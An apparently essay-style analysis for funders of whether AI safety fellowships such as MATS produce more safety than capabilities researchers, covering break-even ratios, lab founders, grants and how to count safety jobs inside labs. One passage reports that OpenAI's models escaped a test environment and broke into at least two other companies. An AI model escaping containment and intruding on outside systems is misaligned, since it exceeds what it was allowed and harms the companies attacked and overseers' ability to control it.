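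The second reason is neglectedness. Another person adds less to a field of thousands, where most of the good questions already have someone working on them, than to a small field, where a newcomer can pick up a promising question that nobody has tried. Safety research is much smaller than capabilities research, so one more person should make more difference there. This seems right, but it assumes that the newcomer can find a useful question and a supervisor. The shortage of supervisors at safety organisations lowers v, even though the field is small.

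Many participants would also have gone into machine learning without any help. In 2023 the median MATS scholar was a master's or PhD student in machine learning, computer science, maths or physics, and only 10% were undergraduates. Mentors mostly chose people who were already involved in AI. Kidd concluded that most would have ended up in the field regardless.

This is a reason to lower c, the number of capabilities researchers the programme adds, but not the harm each one does. The programme can still add to frontier capabilities work by redirecting people who would have worked in machine learning anyway, such as a PhD student who would have built recommendation systems for a shop but joins a pretraining team after a fellowship. The same evidence also lowers s. When MATS asked how people had heard about its summer 2023 programme, the 381 answers showed that they generally came from the AI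 safety and effective altruism communities, so some of them would presumably have gone into safety research anyway.

The value of h also depends on whom the lab would have hired instead. If a MATS graduate takes a job that would otherwise have gone to someone nearly as good, h is only the difference between the two. That would make h small for ordinary engineering jobs with many applicants. But if the lab hires everyone who meets its standard and still wants more, the graduate adds a whole researcher. This is probably the case for the most specialised teams at frontier labs, because these labs compete so hard for experienced people.

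A commenter on Bergal's essay suggested that safety training might make capabilities researchers less harmful, because they would be more likely to switch to safety if the evidence got worse. But they could also use what they had learned about safety to build stronger models. The commenter guessed that the overall effect was good but gave no examples.

### A better ratio and less time

The same commenter illustrated the neglectedness argument with invented numbers. Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, a ratio of 10 to 1. If a programme then sends 500 people into each field, the totals become 10,500 and 1,500, a ratio of 7 to 1. In this example, the programme improves the balance even though half its graduates go into capabilities, a share the commenter thought was very pessimistic for MATS.

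The figure of 1,000 is about right for the whole safety field. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts 600 technical staff. If we start from only those 600, the ratio of capabilities researchers to safety researchers would fall from about 17 to 1 to about 10 to 1, an even bigger improvement than if we start from 1,000.

Whether the ratio is the right measure depends on what the world is short of. Suppose that powerful AI is ten years away at the current pace, with 10,000 capabilities researchers, and that the pace is proportional to their number. Building it then takes 100,000 researcher-years.

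| | Before | After 500 people join each field |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities researchers | 10,000 | 10,500 |
| Safety researchers | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Years until powerful AI | 10 | 9.5 |
| Researcher-years of safety work done by then | 10,000 | 14,300 |

The programme produces 43% more safety research before powerful AI arrives, but powerful AI arrives nearly six months sooner. This is a good trade if the world lacks safety research. It is a worse one if the world needs time for things that 500 extra researchers can't speed up, such as passing laws or building trust between governments. Some research is also hard to speed up with more people, because each step depends on the result of the previous one.

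In this model, the balance improves whenever the programme adds capabilities and safety researchers in a lower ratio than the existing one. With 10,000 people in capabilities and 1,000 in safety, the break-even ratio is 10. Adding one person at a time gives the same result. One more capabilities researcher brings powerful AI forward by about nine hours, so each of the 1,000 safety researchers loses nine hours, or about one researcher-year in total. One more safety researcher adds ten researcher-years, enough to offset about ten more capabilities researchers.

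A delay could also have value beyond the extra time for safety research. If a year's delay is worth as much as a year's work by N safety researchers, counting everything the world could do with the year, the break-even ratio becomes 10,000/N. If only research counts, N is 1,000 and the ratio is 10, as before. The programme that sends equal numbers into each field fails to break even once N passes 10,000, or ten times the safety field's annual output. The programme with eight safety researchers per capabilities researcher fails to break even once N passes 80,000, or 80 times that output.

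Ten times is easy to believe if you think AI will only go well with strict laws or an international agreement. Whether eighty times is extreme depends on how much you think the field's output is worth. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said in the discussion of Bergal's essay that most current alignment work is useless, as he thinks most work in any field is. Someone who thinks the average safety researcher achieves almost nothing could arrive at eighty without placing an unusual value on time.

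The model simplifies a good deal. Progress in AI also depends on computing power, so 5% more researchers should speed it up by less than 5%. But AI systems now do part of the research, so an advance today can make the next one come faster, which could increase the nine hours.

Some researchers have argued that speeding up AI early does little harm, or even helps. Paul Christiano, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, wrote that investing more in language models now would significantly slow progress later, because people would use up the easy improvements sooner. Without that investment, he expected unused potential, known as an overhang, to build up before a more sudden jump. If he is right, h is smaller than it looks.

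*What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026) rejects this. Richard Ngo worked on safety at DeepMind and later at OpenAI, and he watched colleagues use the overhang argument to defend work on whichever part of AI they wanted to advance. Each assumed that something else would hold progress back. He says that once people had used the argument for algorithms, investment and public awareness, almost nothing was left to limit progress except the supply of chips. Even that might not be enough if AI systems can improve their own software, a possibility many of the same people now take seriously.

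Ngo's simpler assumption, that doing things earlier lets people do more later, seems safer for a funder. The overhang argument could be true in a particular case, but people who want to work at a lab have a motive to believe it even when it is false.

### One founder can outweigh hundreds of median researchers

All the estimates so far compare median researchers, but a few people have far more influence than the median. If a programme trains 99 ordinary people and one who starts a frontier lab, the average effect of its graduates depends mostly on the founder.

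MATS's own figures can be used to estimate how much harm a single founder would have to do to cancel the program's safety benefit. If 80% of its first 446 fellows do safety work and 10% do capabilities work, MATS has produced about 357 safety researchers and 45 capabilities researchers. On Kidd's estimate, the 45 cancel between 4.5 and 9 of the safety researchers. To cancel the remaining safety researchers, one founder would have to do as much harm as roughly 1,700 to 3,500 median capabilities researchers. If only a quarter of the safety researchers owe their careers to MATS, the founder would have to do as much harm as 400 to 850 median capabilities researchers.

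A founder of OpenAI or Anthropic could plausibly have had an effect that large. A funder should also ask how likely a programme is to produce such a person. If there is a one in ten chance that the 446 fellows include one, the harm would have to be ten times as large as if it were certain for the expected loss to cancel the gain.

Exceptional people work in safety too, and they raise v. If they were equally common and equally influential in both fields, the break-even ratio wouldn't change. The objection therefore depends on exceptional people having more effect in capabilities, and there are at least two reasons to think they do. Investors will give a talented founder of an AI company far more money than donors give the founder of a safety charity. Progress in capabilities may also be easier. A commenter on *What just happened?*, the previous post in Ngo's series, gave this as the main reason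 people who set out to advance alignment had advanced capabilities more.

### The founding of the labs

Critics can point to influential examples. Shane Legg warned in talks about the dangers of powerful AI before he co-founded DeepMind. Dario Amodei was the lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early agenda for practical safety research. He then led the scaling up of language models at OpenAI, partly on the grounds that safety research needed stronger models, and later co-founded Anthropic.

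Geoffrey Irving's move from OpenAI to DeepMind is perhaps the best evidence that one person can change a lab's direction. According to Ngo, DeepMind's leaders had paid little attention to OpenAI's first language models. Some of them believed an AI needed to act in a world, real or simulated, before it could become generally intelligent. Irving, an alignment researcher, knew how far OpenAI had got and argued that language was enough. In 2020 he and Jack Rae began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, which Ngo quotes, credits Irving's arrival with tipping the company toward language models.

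DeepMind would surely have built large language models eventually, at the latest after ChatGPT succeeded. Irving made this happen sooner, though nobody can say how much sooner. He is now chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, so a fair account of his career would include large contributions to both capabilities and safety.

Ngo complains that a community that set out to advance alignment faster than capabilities did roughly the opposite, and then failed to hold anyone to account. He doesn't claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world. He also distrusts calculations about marginal effects, because they leave so much room for choice that people under pressure from an employer, or eager to matter, will tend to find the answer that suits them. This warning applies to v/h, where the published guesses span a factor of twenty and nobody has shown how to check them.

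Ngo seems to have changed his mind about this kind of calculation. In 2022 a critic of people who took jobs at the labs described him as willing to accept five capabilities researchers for each safety researcher. Four years later he replied that the critic had been much closer to the correct position than he had. He thought they both should have first asked whether anyone could clearly distinguish the two kinds of research.

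*Did the alignment community underestimate its power?*, a 2026 response to Ngo, bears on how much difference the founders made. It points out that the three labs' lead was fragile, using an index of model capabilities from the research group Epoch AI. In July 2024, a Meta model was one point behind Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on that index. China's DeepSeek caught the industry's attention in January 2025, and by July xAI's Grok 4 had drawn level with OpenAI's o3.

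This suggests that others would have built similar systems before long, but it doesn't show when they would have started. Meta and DeepSeek followed a route that OpenAI had already shown to work. xAI is not independent evidence either, because its founder, Elon Musk, had co-founded OpenAI.

The history is also weak evidence about training programmes. MATS did not exist when any of the three labs began, and their founders were able to start companies without a 12-week fellowship. It is better evidence about the effect of spreading the idea that AI will be enormously powerful and dangerous. Some ambitious people who accept that idea will decide that they should build such AI first. A fellowship that selects for ambition and teaches the same idea runs some of the same risk, particularly if, like MATS, it is proud of how many founders it produces.

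### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

The clearest case of charitable money going to a future frontier lab is Open Philanthropy's March 2017 grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit that mostly did research to advance AI (*OpenAI — General Support*, 2017). Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board and shared oversight of its safety and governance work with another board member.

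Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI and relatively little from the money. It reasoned that if powerful AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important, and would have more influence than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. That prediction turned out to be very good. The grant page also disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, both then at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The people judging whether OpenAI's leaders shared the funder's values therefore already knew them personally.

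The harm from the $30 million grant depends on what OpenAI would have done without it. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money, later put the probability that OpenAI would not have started up at "effectively 0%". He thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have raised its next funding round and set up its for-profit company sooner.

A commenter in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?* replied that the question was whether OpenAI would have had an impressive result to show before its money ran out. The commenter compared its research to drawing balls from an urn, with each draw costing $1 million and having perhaps a 1% chance of winning. On those numbers, a $30 million grant buys 30 draws and a 26% chance of at least one win. The grant adds less if OpenAI has other money. If OpenAI could already pay for 100 draws, 30 more would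 raise its chance from 63% to 73%, and if it could pay for 1,000, they would make practically no difference.

OpenAI's original backers had pledged up to $1 billion, so the last case may be closest, though pledged money isn't always paid. On balance, the grant money probably did little to speed up AI. The effect of the board seat is just as hard to estimate. Moskovitz said that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, and that it was difficult to show what this had changed. Anyone who thinks the grant did great harm or great good is relying on guesses about boardroom conversations.

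### Mechanize

Mechanize is a more recent example, founded by people from an organisation that safety donors had funded. Tamay Besiroglu co-founded Epoch AI in 2022 as a nonprofit that studies trends in AI. In April 2025 he and two other Epoch researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, announced Mechanize, a company that builds simulated workplaces in which AI agents can learn to do jobs. Its stated aim is to fully automate the economy. Fortune reported that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor.

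Open Philanthropy had been one of Epoch's main funders, and some critics said its money had in effect paid for a start-up idea. Nobody in that discussion produced evidence that Open Philanthropy funded Mechanize itself, but it had paid for several years in which Mechanize's founders studied exactly where AI was weak and built a reputation for understanding it. A safety grant can help a capabilities company in this way without anyone intending it.

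The founders would be "traitors" only if they had once agreed with the campaigners, and Epoch may never have shared the campaigners' outlook. As evidence of its values, a commenter quoted a post whose author supported faster AI development so that people could benefit sooner, and was not very concerned about a violent AI takeover. The commenter concluded that most effective altruists had misunderstood Epoch, and that funders should look at an organisation's work as a whole as well as the proposal in front of them. That is good advice, but it relies heavily on funders' ability to judge people, and people's views change.

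Other companies would probably have entered the business without Mechanize. Dina (2026) reported in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* that this rival had money from two venture capital firms and from people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Stanciuc (2026) described in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* another company building simulated jobs for agents, with backing from Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman. Both rounds came more than a year after Mechanize's launch, so Mechanize may have helped show investors that there was a market. Even so, demand from the labs would have attracted someone, and the founders probably brought the work forward by months.

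### If you count the labs, count the benefits too

In the 2026 discussion of Bergal's essay, one participant argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were all, loosely speaking, results of capacity-building about extreme risks. The participant wasn't sure the labs should be counted, but thought that if they are, the whole effort has probably done much more harm than good so far.

Habryka thought this plausible but far from obvious. He answered that anyone who counts the costs that broadly must count the benefits just as broadly. The people who warned about AI early now have a long public record of taking the problem seriously for altruistic reasons, and others turn to them when deciding what to do. He thought this benefit might outweigh the harm from speeding up AI.

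Bergal similarly argued that if capacity-building is blamed for the labs, it should also be credited with the wider movement to prevent catastrophes. Bergal's intuition is that the world would be worse off without that movement. Bergal also thinks that without the acceleration, people would not have gained much useful time and would have faced the same risks knowing less about them.

80,000 Hours points to some of these benefits, including international summits, export controls, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But governments also became interested because AI had suddenly become impressive, which was partly the result of the labs speeding up its development. A critic can reasonably ask whether the institutes would have been needed so urgently if AI had progressed more slowly. Supporters have a stronger case for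 crediting the movement with the institutes when they can show that particular people from it founded or staffed them.

Anthropic could count as either a harm or a benefit. A reader of Ngo's series argued that Anthropic had done more good alignment work than whichever company would otherwise have taken its place, and would probably support efforts to pause. Ngo answers that Amodei's earlier work at OpenAI helped create the race in which Anthropic now says it must compete. Counting broadly therefore doesn't produce a total, but it mostly stops critics from listing three labs as harms without listing any benefits.

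### Acceleration when AI already has billions of dollars

Bergal also argues that a new training programme can't speed up AI as much as the safety movement may have in the past, because so much money and interest now comes from people with no connection to the movement. For most programmes, Bergal expects the benefit of adding useful people to far outweigh the acceleration they cause.

The sums have grown. Rojas (2026), in *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch*, reported that the new AI lab had already raised $200 million in June. The $1 billion round alone was 33 times Open Philanthropy's entire grant to OpenAI. Mirendil's chief executive used to help lead a team at Google DeepMind, so the big companies can now produce founders of new labs by themselves. Ngo cites figures that put AI investment at 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025.

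This is a strong reply to the worry about ordinary graduates. One more engineer is a much smaller share of the workforce than in 2017, and a charity that refuses to train that engineer will not slow a company that can pay almost anything for staff.

This argument is a weaker reply to the worry about exceptional people. When money is plentiful and talent is scarce, a person with a good idea can get funding much faster than before. Most founders in 2017 could not have raised the backing that Mirendil found in five months. People close to the safety movement now also control large sums. Ngo complains that Situational Awareness, an investment fund he associates with the movement, put $400 million into relieving a shortage in chip production. The effect of founders could therefore stay large even as the effect of a typical graduate shrinks.

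The comparison also depends on how close powerful AI is. If it is only a few years away, a programme starting now has less time to speed it up, but each month of speed-up removes a larger share of the time left. The value of a lost month therefore depends on timelines, although Bergal's argument does not, since one engineer is a small share of the workforce either way.

Habryka ended up somewhere between the supporters and the critics. He thinks some capacity-building is predictably extremely good and some predictably extremely bad, and that the bad kind undermines what the good kind has achieved. As a rough test, he looks at where a programme puts people. He expects harm if it mostly moves them into places where the incentives favour building stronger AI or gaining personal power, and good if it puts them where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening.

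A funder therefore needs to estimate v/h separately for each programme. A policy fellowship whose graduates advise governments is unlikely to produce the founders of the next AI lab, so it looks worthwhile at any reasonable ratio. An engineering programme with many lab mentors needs a closer look, especially at its most ambitious graduates. If one of them has left to start a capabilities company, that case deserves more of the funder's time than whether the programme loses 5% or 10% of its ordinary researchers.

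## Deciding how to count safety jobs inside frontier labs

A funder can count a graduate on a lab's safety team as a success or a loss, and that choice can decide the verdict on a whole programme. Suppose 80 of a programme's 90 graduates work in safety research, including 40 on safety teams at frontier labs, and the other 10 work in capabilities research. The funder could count those 40 as safety researchers, leave them out, or count them as capabilities researchers. The last three columns give the programme's net value, measured in safety researchers, for three guesses about how much harm a capabilities researcher does relative to the good a safety researcher does.

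| The 40 count as | Safety to capabilities | Harm is a fifth of the good | Harm equals the good | Harm is four times the good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 80:10 | 78 | 70 | 40 |
| Nothing | 40:10 | 38 | 30 | 0 |
| Capabilities | 40:50 | 30 | −10 | −160 |

A fifth is the low end of Kidd's break-even range. On that guess, the programme does more good than harm however the funder counts the lab staff, though each net safety researcher costs 2.6 times as much if they count as capabilities researchers. If a capabilities researcher does as much harm as a safety researcher does good, the same 90 careers make the programme either clearly worthwhile or harmful, depending on how the funder counts the lab staff.

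### Work that needs a lab's models

One reason to count these jobs as gains is that access to a lab's models, tools and staff can improve a safety researcher's work, as 80,000 Hours argues in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023). Someone who writes a company's rules for releasing models can also talk to the people who will have to follow them. 80,000 Hours thinks a person in such a job can reduce risk even if the company as a whole is increasing it.

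In 2024, for example, OpenAI researchers used a method called deliberative alignment to train o1, a reasoning model, to think through written safety rules before answering. Outsiders could not have done this because they had no way to retrain o1. The work also applied directly to a model that OpenAI was about to sell, whereas an outside group that finds a flaw has to persuade the company to fix it.

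Published safety research rarely depends on access like this. A 2026 study collected 521 safety papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025 and used a language model to score how much each one's main result depended on advanced AI. The study obtained scores for 477 of them.

| What the main result needed | All scored work | Most-cited quarter | Work with a lab author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory alone, or models behind the frontier | 64.4% | 44.8% | 47.3% |
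| Stronger models helped, but weaker ones also showed the result | 32.9% | 47.9% | 46.6% |
| A frontier model | 2.7% | 7.3% | 6.1% |

Work on controlling and monitoring AI systems had the highest share needing a frontier model, at 8.9%. This makes sense, since researchers can't properly test a method for supervising a treacherous model on one too weak to cause trouble. In interpretability, 86.5% of the work needed nothing from the frontier. Researchers who need a frontier model don't always need a job at a lab, because outsiders can use many such models once they are on sale. Of the 330 papers for which the study could compare types of model access, only 1.8%, or about six, relied solely on a lab's internal models.

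On these figures, nearly half of the labs' published safety work could in principle have been done elsewhere. The labs seem to produce more than their share of influential work, with authors on 36% of the papers and 52% of the most-cited ones. But that may be partly because they hire people who were already good and because a famous company's papers attract readers.

The scores are rough. The study's author checked ten by hand and agreed with five. The other five differed by one point on a four-point scale, and none involved the top score. Rewriting the instructions to favour the labs' view still put only 5% of a test sample in the top category. A more serious gap is that the study leaves out unpublished work inside the labs, where researchers probably depend most on the newest models.

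The study also estimates only how much safety research benefits from stronger models, while critics of lab jobs worry about how much safety research contributes to making models stronger. A paper that needed only a small open model could still help a lab build a better product. The scores don't show whether a finding was useful or whether any company adopted it.

### Can staff change what a lab does?

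Supporters also hope that concerned employees will press their companies to behave better. 80,000 Hours advises people to treat this as a bonus rather than a main reason for taking a job. It warns that internal complaints and resignations often make no difference and can backfire.

A July 2026 letter provides some evidence. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing AI development. On the day the letter appeared, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signatories in *Pacing the Frontier*. The copy listed 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Carlsmith signed, as did many safety researchers, including Victoria Krakovna and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind.

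This is weak evidence that employees can make a lab do something it doesn't want to do. The signatories addressed Washington, and Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they asked no company to slow down now. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was one of the signatories. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. The employees who signed may be sincere and brave, but a statement that their bosses signed or helped to shape puts little pressure on those bosses.

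The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* and relayed a count that put signatories at 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google's AI operation, using staff numbers from LinkedIn. Years of hiring people worried about AI may have made Anthropic's leaders more willing to support a slowdown, but it is just as possible that people sign more readily when the chief executive has signed. One very senior signature evidently didn't settle Meta's position, since its chief scientist signed on the same day that Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", as The Next Web reported in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

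OpenAI did take one costly step that month when it paused some of its own model training. Altman said a security breach had forced the pause, after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into at least two other companies. Safety staff may have argued for the pause, but Axios attributes it to the breach.

Working at a lab may also make people less blunt. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI, objected that the letter played down the danger. The letter opened with the hope of a "dramatically better future" and never mentioned extinction. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was soft but thought that so many senior people would not have signed anything much stronger.

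The *Pacing the Frontier* letter is better evidence that lab employees can now speak in public. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind wrote that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns (Platformer, *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*). Two years later, 867 people signed *Pacing the Frontier* by name on the first day. Another 267, nearly a quarter of the signatories, signed anonymously. Jacob Coxon signed by name but resigned from Anthropic two months later, so speaking from inside was evidently not enough for him.

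Carlsmith's case supports the same conclusion. When he joined Anthropic, he wrote that the company had a serious chance of helping to cause human extinction, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He thought Anthropic did more good than harm, though he was less sure of this than he would have liked. He would have been willing to work there even if he had thought it harmful overall, provided his own work did good. In March 2026, four months into the job, he published an essay on restraining AI development, and he linked to it when he signed the letter.

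He also answered the objection that people who want to restrain AI companies should work outside them, arguing that labs can make restraint easier by testing their models for danger, sharing convincing evidence of it and supporting regulation. But his essay explains his hopes before starting the job, so it can't show that Anthropic has made any decision differently because he was there. He was also a well-known writer who had agreed terms for his public writing in advance, and a 25-year-old leaving a fellowship can't expect the same treatment.

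A funder should therefore give most graduates little credit for influence unless someone can name a decision that the graduate changed. The people who drafted Anthropic's 2023 responsible scaling policy, which set out precautions for more capable models, could meet that standard. According to 80,000 Hours, the policy seems to have led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar ones.

Influence is also a poor reason to favour safety jobs in particular. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, signed the letter too, and wrote that a rapid acceleration in capabilities might be dangerous for society. A funder who counts a job as a gain because a worried person holds it would have to count Joseph's job as well, and would no longer be distinguishing safety jobs from capabilities jobs.

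### Safety work that improves the product

Remmelt Ellen, a critic of the labs, thinks even sincere safety researchers do harm by working at them. Ellen's *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* (2024) argues that safety teams can't catch up while their colleagues keep making models larger and connecting them to more of the world. It also argues that methods for inspecting and aligning models help companies turn them into products, and that research into dangerous abilities can give others ideas for building those abilities.

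The best example for this argument is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which safety researchers helped develop and which made chat assistants worth paying for. 80,000 Hours disagrees with Ellen about lab jobs but accepts that the method has arguably sped up the whole field. It guesses that a lot of alignment research still reduces risk on balance, but admits that people disagree strongly about which research does.

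A funder can roughly estimate how much to discount a safety job inside a lab. Suppose a lab safety researcher does as much good as any other safety researcher but also speeds up AI by *a* times as much as a typical capabilities researcher. If the harm done by five capabilities researchers cancels the good done by one safety researcher (a break-even ratio of 5), the job is worth 1 − *a*/5 of an ordinary safety job. Someone who speeds up AI as much as a typical capabilities researcher (*a* = 1) would still count as 0.8 of a safety researcher, and the value reaches zero when *a* is 5. The inventors of the human-feedback method may well have passed that point, given how much money chat assistants brought into AI, but someone studying the internals of a small model almost certainly hasn't.

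If a capabilities researcher does as much harm as a safety researcher does good, the formula becomes 1 − *a*, and even ordinary product work can cancel the benefit. Counting lab safety staff fully as capabilities researchers requires the stronger assumption that they do nothing useful for safety.

That last assumption is more plausible than it sounds. A commenter on Bergal's essay worried about methods that keep today's models well behaved but will fail on much more capable ones. Such a method makes the current model more useful, which brings in money for the next one, without solving the problem for much more capable models. The commenter used to believe an extreme version of this, that most such work backfires, and still knows people who do.

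But the same commenter acknowledged that temporary methods might be enough if each one stayed ahead of the models it had to control. Researchers could then use well-behaved models to help work out how to control the next ones. The danger comes when a company deploys models slightly beyond what its methods can handle. Whether this research helps therefore depends partly on how cautious the company is, and a junior safety researcher has little say in that.

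Safety research could also do harm by making a dangerous model look safe enough to release. Suppose a company will release a model if it puts the chance of catastrophe below 5%, while society would accept only 0.1%. The company holds back a model with a 20% risk, then releases it after its safety team cuts the risk to 4%. The model is five times safer, but its release raises the world's risk from zero to 4%.

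This happens only if the company would otherwise have waited and no rival is ready to go ahead. If a competitor would release a similar model at 20% risk, and would use the same research to make it safer, the research cuts the world's risk from 20% to 4%. *Pacing the Frontier* says competition puts each company under intense pressure not to slow down alone. If that is right, the second case is closer to the truth, and safety research at the labs is more useful than the first case suggests.

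### Research that only careful labs adopt

A 2026 essay argues that technical safety research can raise risk when no government enforces the results. Its author reasons as follows:

- Labs with stronger models improve faster, because they attract more investment and their models help build the next ones.
- Careful labs move more slowly, because they run more tests and turn down some profitable work.
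- Without enforcement, careful labs adopt new safeguards and reckless labs ignore them.
- Each new safeguard therefore slows the careful labs further, until a reckless lab leads.

The author thinks the claim that caution slows a lab down is perhaps the weakest step in the argument, and acknowledges that the top labs have similar capabilities despite differing on safety. Reinforcement learning from human feedback doesn't fit the argument either, because it made models more useful, which gave labs a commercial reason to adopt it whatever they thought about safety.

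Critics are in effect worried about two kinds of safety method. If a method improves the product, every lab will adopt it, and it may speed them all up. Mainly careful labs will adopt methods that take extra time or money, and doing so may put them at a disadvantage. A researcher can avoid both problems by reducing the time or money a safeguard takes without making the model more capable. Researchers inside a lab are well placed to do this because they can see how much time and money its safeguards take.

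The argument about enforcement also applies to research done outside the labs. If METR publishes a demanding new test, only careful labs will run it, whoever employs its inventor. The essay is therefore a better argument for funding policy work, as its author recommends, than for giving less weight to graduates who join labs.

### Reputation and incentives

Ellen also objects that a visible safety team makes a lab look responsible, which helps it recruit idealistic engineers for capabilities work, win over politicians and reassure customers. Every graduate of a respected fellowship who joins adds a little to that reputation. Carlsmith accepted that joining Anthropic might signal more trust in the company than he felt, and he published his criticisms partly to correct that impression. Few graduates will write several thousand words about their doubts before starting a job, and those who do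 would have fewer readers than he did.

A safety team plausibly helps a lab recruit capabilities researchers, since people choose between labs partly on their reputation for safety, but nobody has measured how many join for that reason. The effect would mostly be to move staff from one lab to another, and the harm would be small if those people were going to build stronger models anyway.

One reply to Ellen was that a lab will fill its safety jobs anyway, perhaps with people who care less about the danger. On this view, refusing the job barely hurts the lab's reputation and makes its safety work slightly worse. Ellen answered that this treats a decision by many people as if one person were making it. If 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending the labs, she said, a whole community would see that something was wrong. She would rather have less talented people take the jobs.

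80,000 Hours is skeptical of excusing harmful work on the grounds that someone else would do the job anyway. A job offer is some evidence that the candidate would do the work better than the runner-up, and labs that pay so much and hire so fast seem to be short of talent. The claim also weakens the case for safety jobs, because a graduate who takes a job from someone nearly as good adds little unless the runner-up finds useful safety work elsewhere or the lab was ready to hire both.

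Many of these jobs do worse under Habryka's test, which is whether a job's incentives favour building stronger AI or helping others understand it. A safety researcher whose shares gain value as the company's sales grow, and whose manager has a product to launch, fails the test. A colleague who publishes evidence that the company's models deceive people comes closer to passing, but is still paid in the same shares.

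Lab staff disagree about how much the shares matter. One reader told Carlsmith that anyone who helps evaluate Claude should make sure they wouldn't lose a fortune if it were found unsafe. Another Anthropic employee replied that shares were a tiny part of their own bias compared with their social circle, a secure high-status job and the pleasure of having inside knowledge. That reply is not reassuring, because refusing the shares would leave those other influences in place.

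Carlsmith decided to accept shares for now and keep the question under review. He also pointed out that asking safety staff to refuse shares could leave them earning much less than capabilities staff at the same company, which would make people who care about both safety and money more likely to choose capabilities. Paying safety staff the same total in cash would avoid this, but that is up to the labs.

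Habryka has also doubted the larger plan these jobs serve. By 2023 he had described Anthropic's strategy as doing capabilities research to earn a seat at the table, then being more careful than the others. He thought this might work, but only if the company's leaders were trustworthy. He felt only slightly better able to judge them than he had been to judge FTX's leaders.

His test is useful for spotting risk but too crude for counting people. He offered it as the best short version of a judgement he couldn't reduce to a sentence, and he expects individual people and organisations to differ from their group. The test is also based on the pressures on a job, even though a funder can often assess the work itself.

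### Judging the role and the team

80,000 Hours suggests avoiding work that mainly speeds up progress towards extremely powerful AI, while allowing exceptions. In 2024 it thought that scaling up models probably contributed most to this acceleration, that better algorithms and data were also important, and that work after the main training run mattered less. That last view is now badly out of date, because labs use reinforcement learning and simulated workplaces after the main training run to teach models to do whole jobs. A role in "post-training" can therefore be close to the centre of capabilities work.

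A funder can adapt the rule by asking what would happen if the graduate's team disappeared. If the lab's next model would be just as capable but more dangerous, or if outsiders would know less about its dangers, the job is safety work. If the model would mainly be less capable or harder to sell, the job is capabilities work, whatever the team is called. Many jobs fall between the two, and a funder can count them in part. The weights below are rough judgements, with a safety researcher at an independent organisation counted as 1.

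| Role at a lab | Suggested count | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models for danger, on a team that can delay a release or publish its results | 1 | Needs early access and helps people outside the lab |
| Methods for supervising models that might resist control | 1 | Hard to test properly on weak models |
| Protecting models from theft | 1 | Reduces misuse and adds little to capabilities |
| Interpretability or theory, with results published | About 0.8 | Useful, but often possible elsewhere |
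| Making products follow instructions and refuse harmful requests | 0 to 0.5 | Reduces some harm and makes the product easier to sell |
| Designing a model's character or written principles | 0.5 to 1 | Depends on whether the work addresses severe risks or mostly customer experience |
| Building training tasks that improve general abilities | Capabilities | Makes the next model stronger, even on a team with a safety title |

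The right to publish findings or delay a launch matters because it distinguishes a safety test from a product check. A team with neither right may still persuade its managers to act on a serious problem, but the funder has to rely on the company's account of that, so half credit seems fair for these jobs.

If 20 of the 40 lab safety staff in the invented programme deserve full credit, 14 deserve half and 6 in fact build training tasks for general abilities, the labs contribute 20 + 7 = 27 safety researchers. Adding the programme's 40 other safety researchers gives 67, against 16 capabilities researchers, or about 4 to 1. That is about half the 8 to 1 the programme would claim, and far better than the 0.8 to 1 a strict critic would give it.

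If a programme knows only that someone "works on safety at OpenAI", half credit is a sensible starting point, and the funder should check whether giving full credit or none would change the decision. Job adverts can't settle how much credit a job deserves. When Ellen complained about the lab jobs that 80,000 Hours was advertising, it removed a software engineering post on a "human data" team because the job looked more focused on capabilities than the advert it originally received had suggested.

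The count can also change after someone is hired. A lab can move a safety researcher to product work, and Ellen warns that an employee who objects may have to choose between complying and losing the job. Someone who tests models for danger in their first year and tunes a coding product in their third should count as a gain for safety in the first year only.

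## Designing a programme that loses fewer people to capabilities work

A programme can try to keep people out of capabilities work at every stage, from its first advert to a graduate's job search. There is little direct evidence that any particular measure works, because programmes publish little about where their graduates go. Some measures cost so little that a funder can ask for them anyway, but others could do more harm than they prevent.

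### Advertising, stipends and required reading

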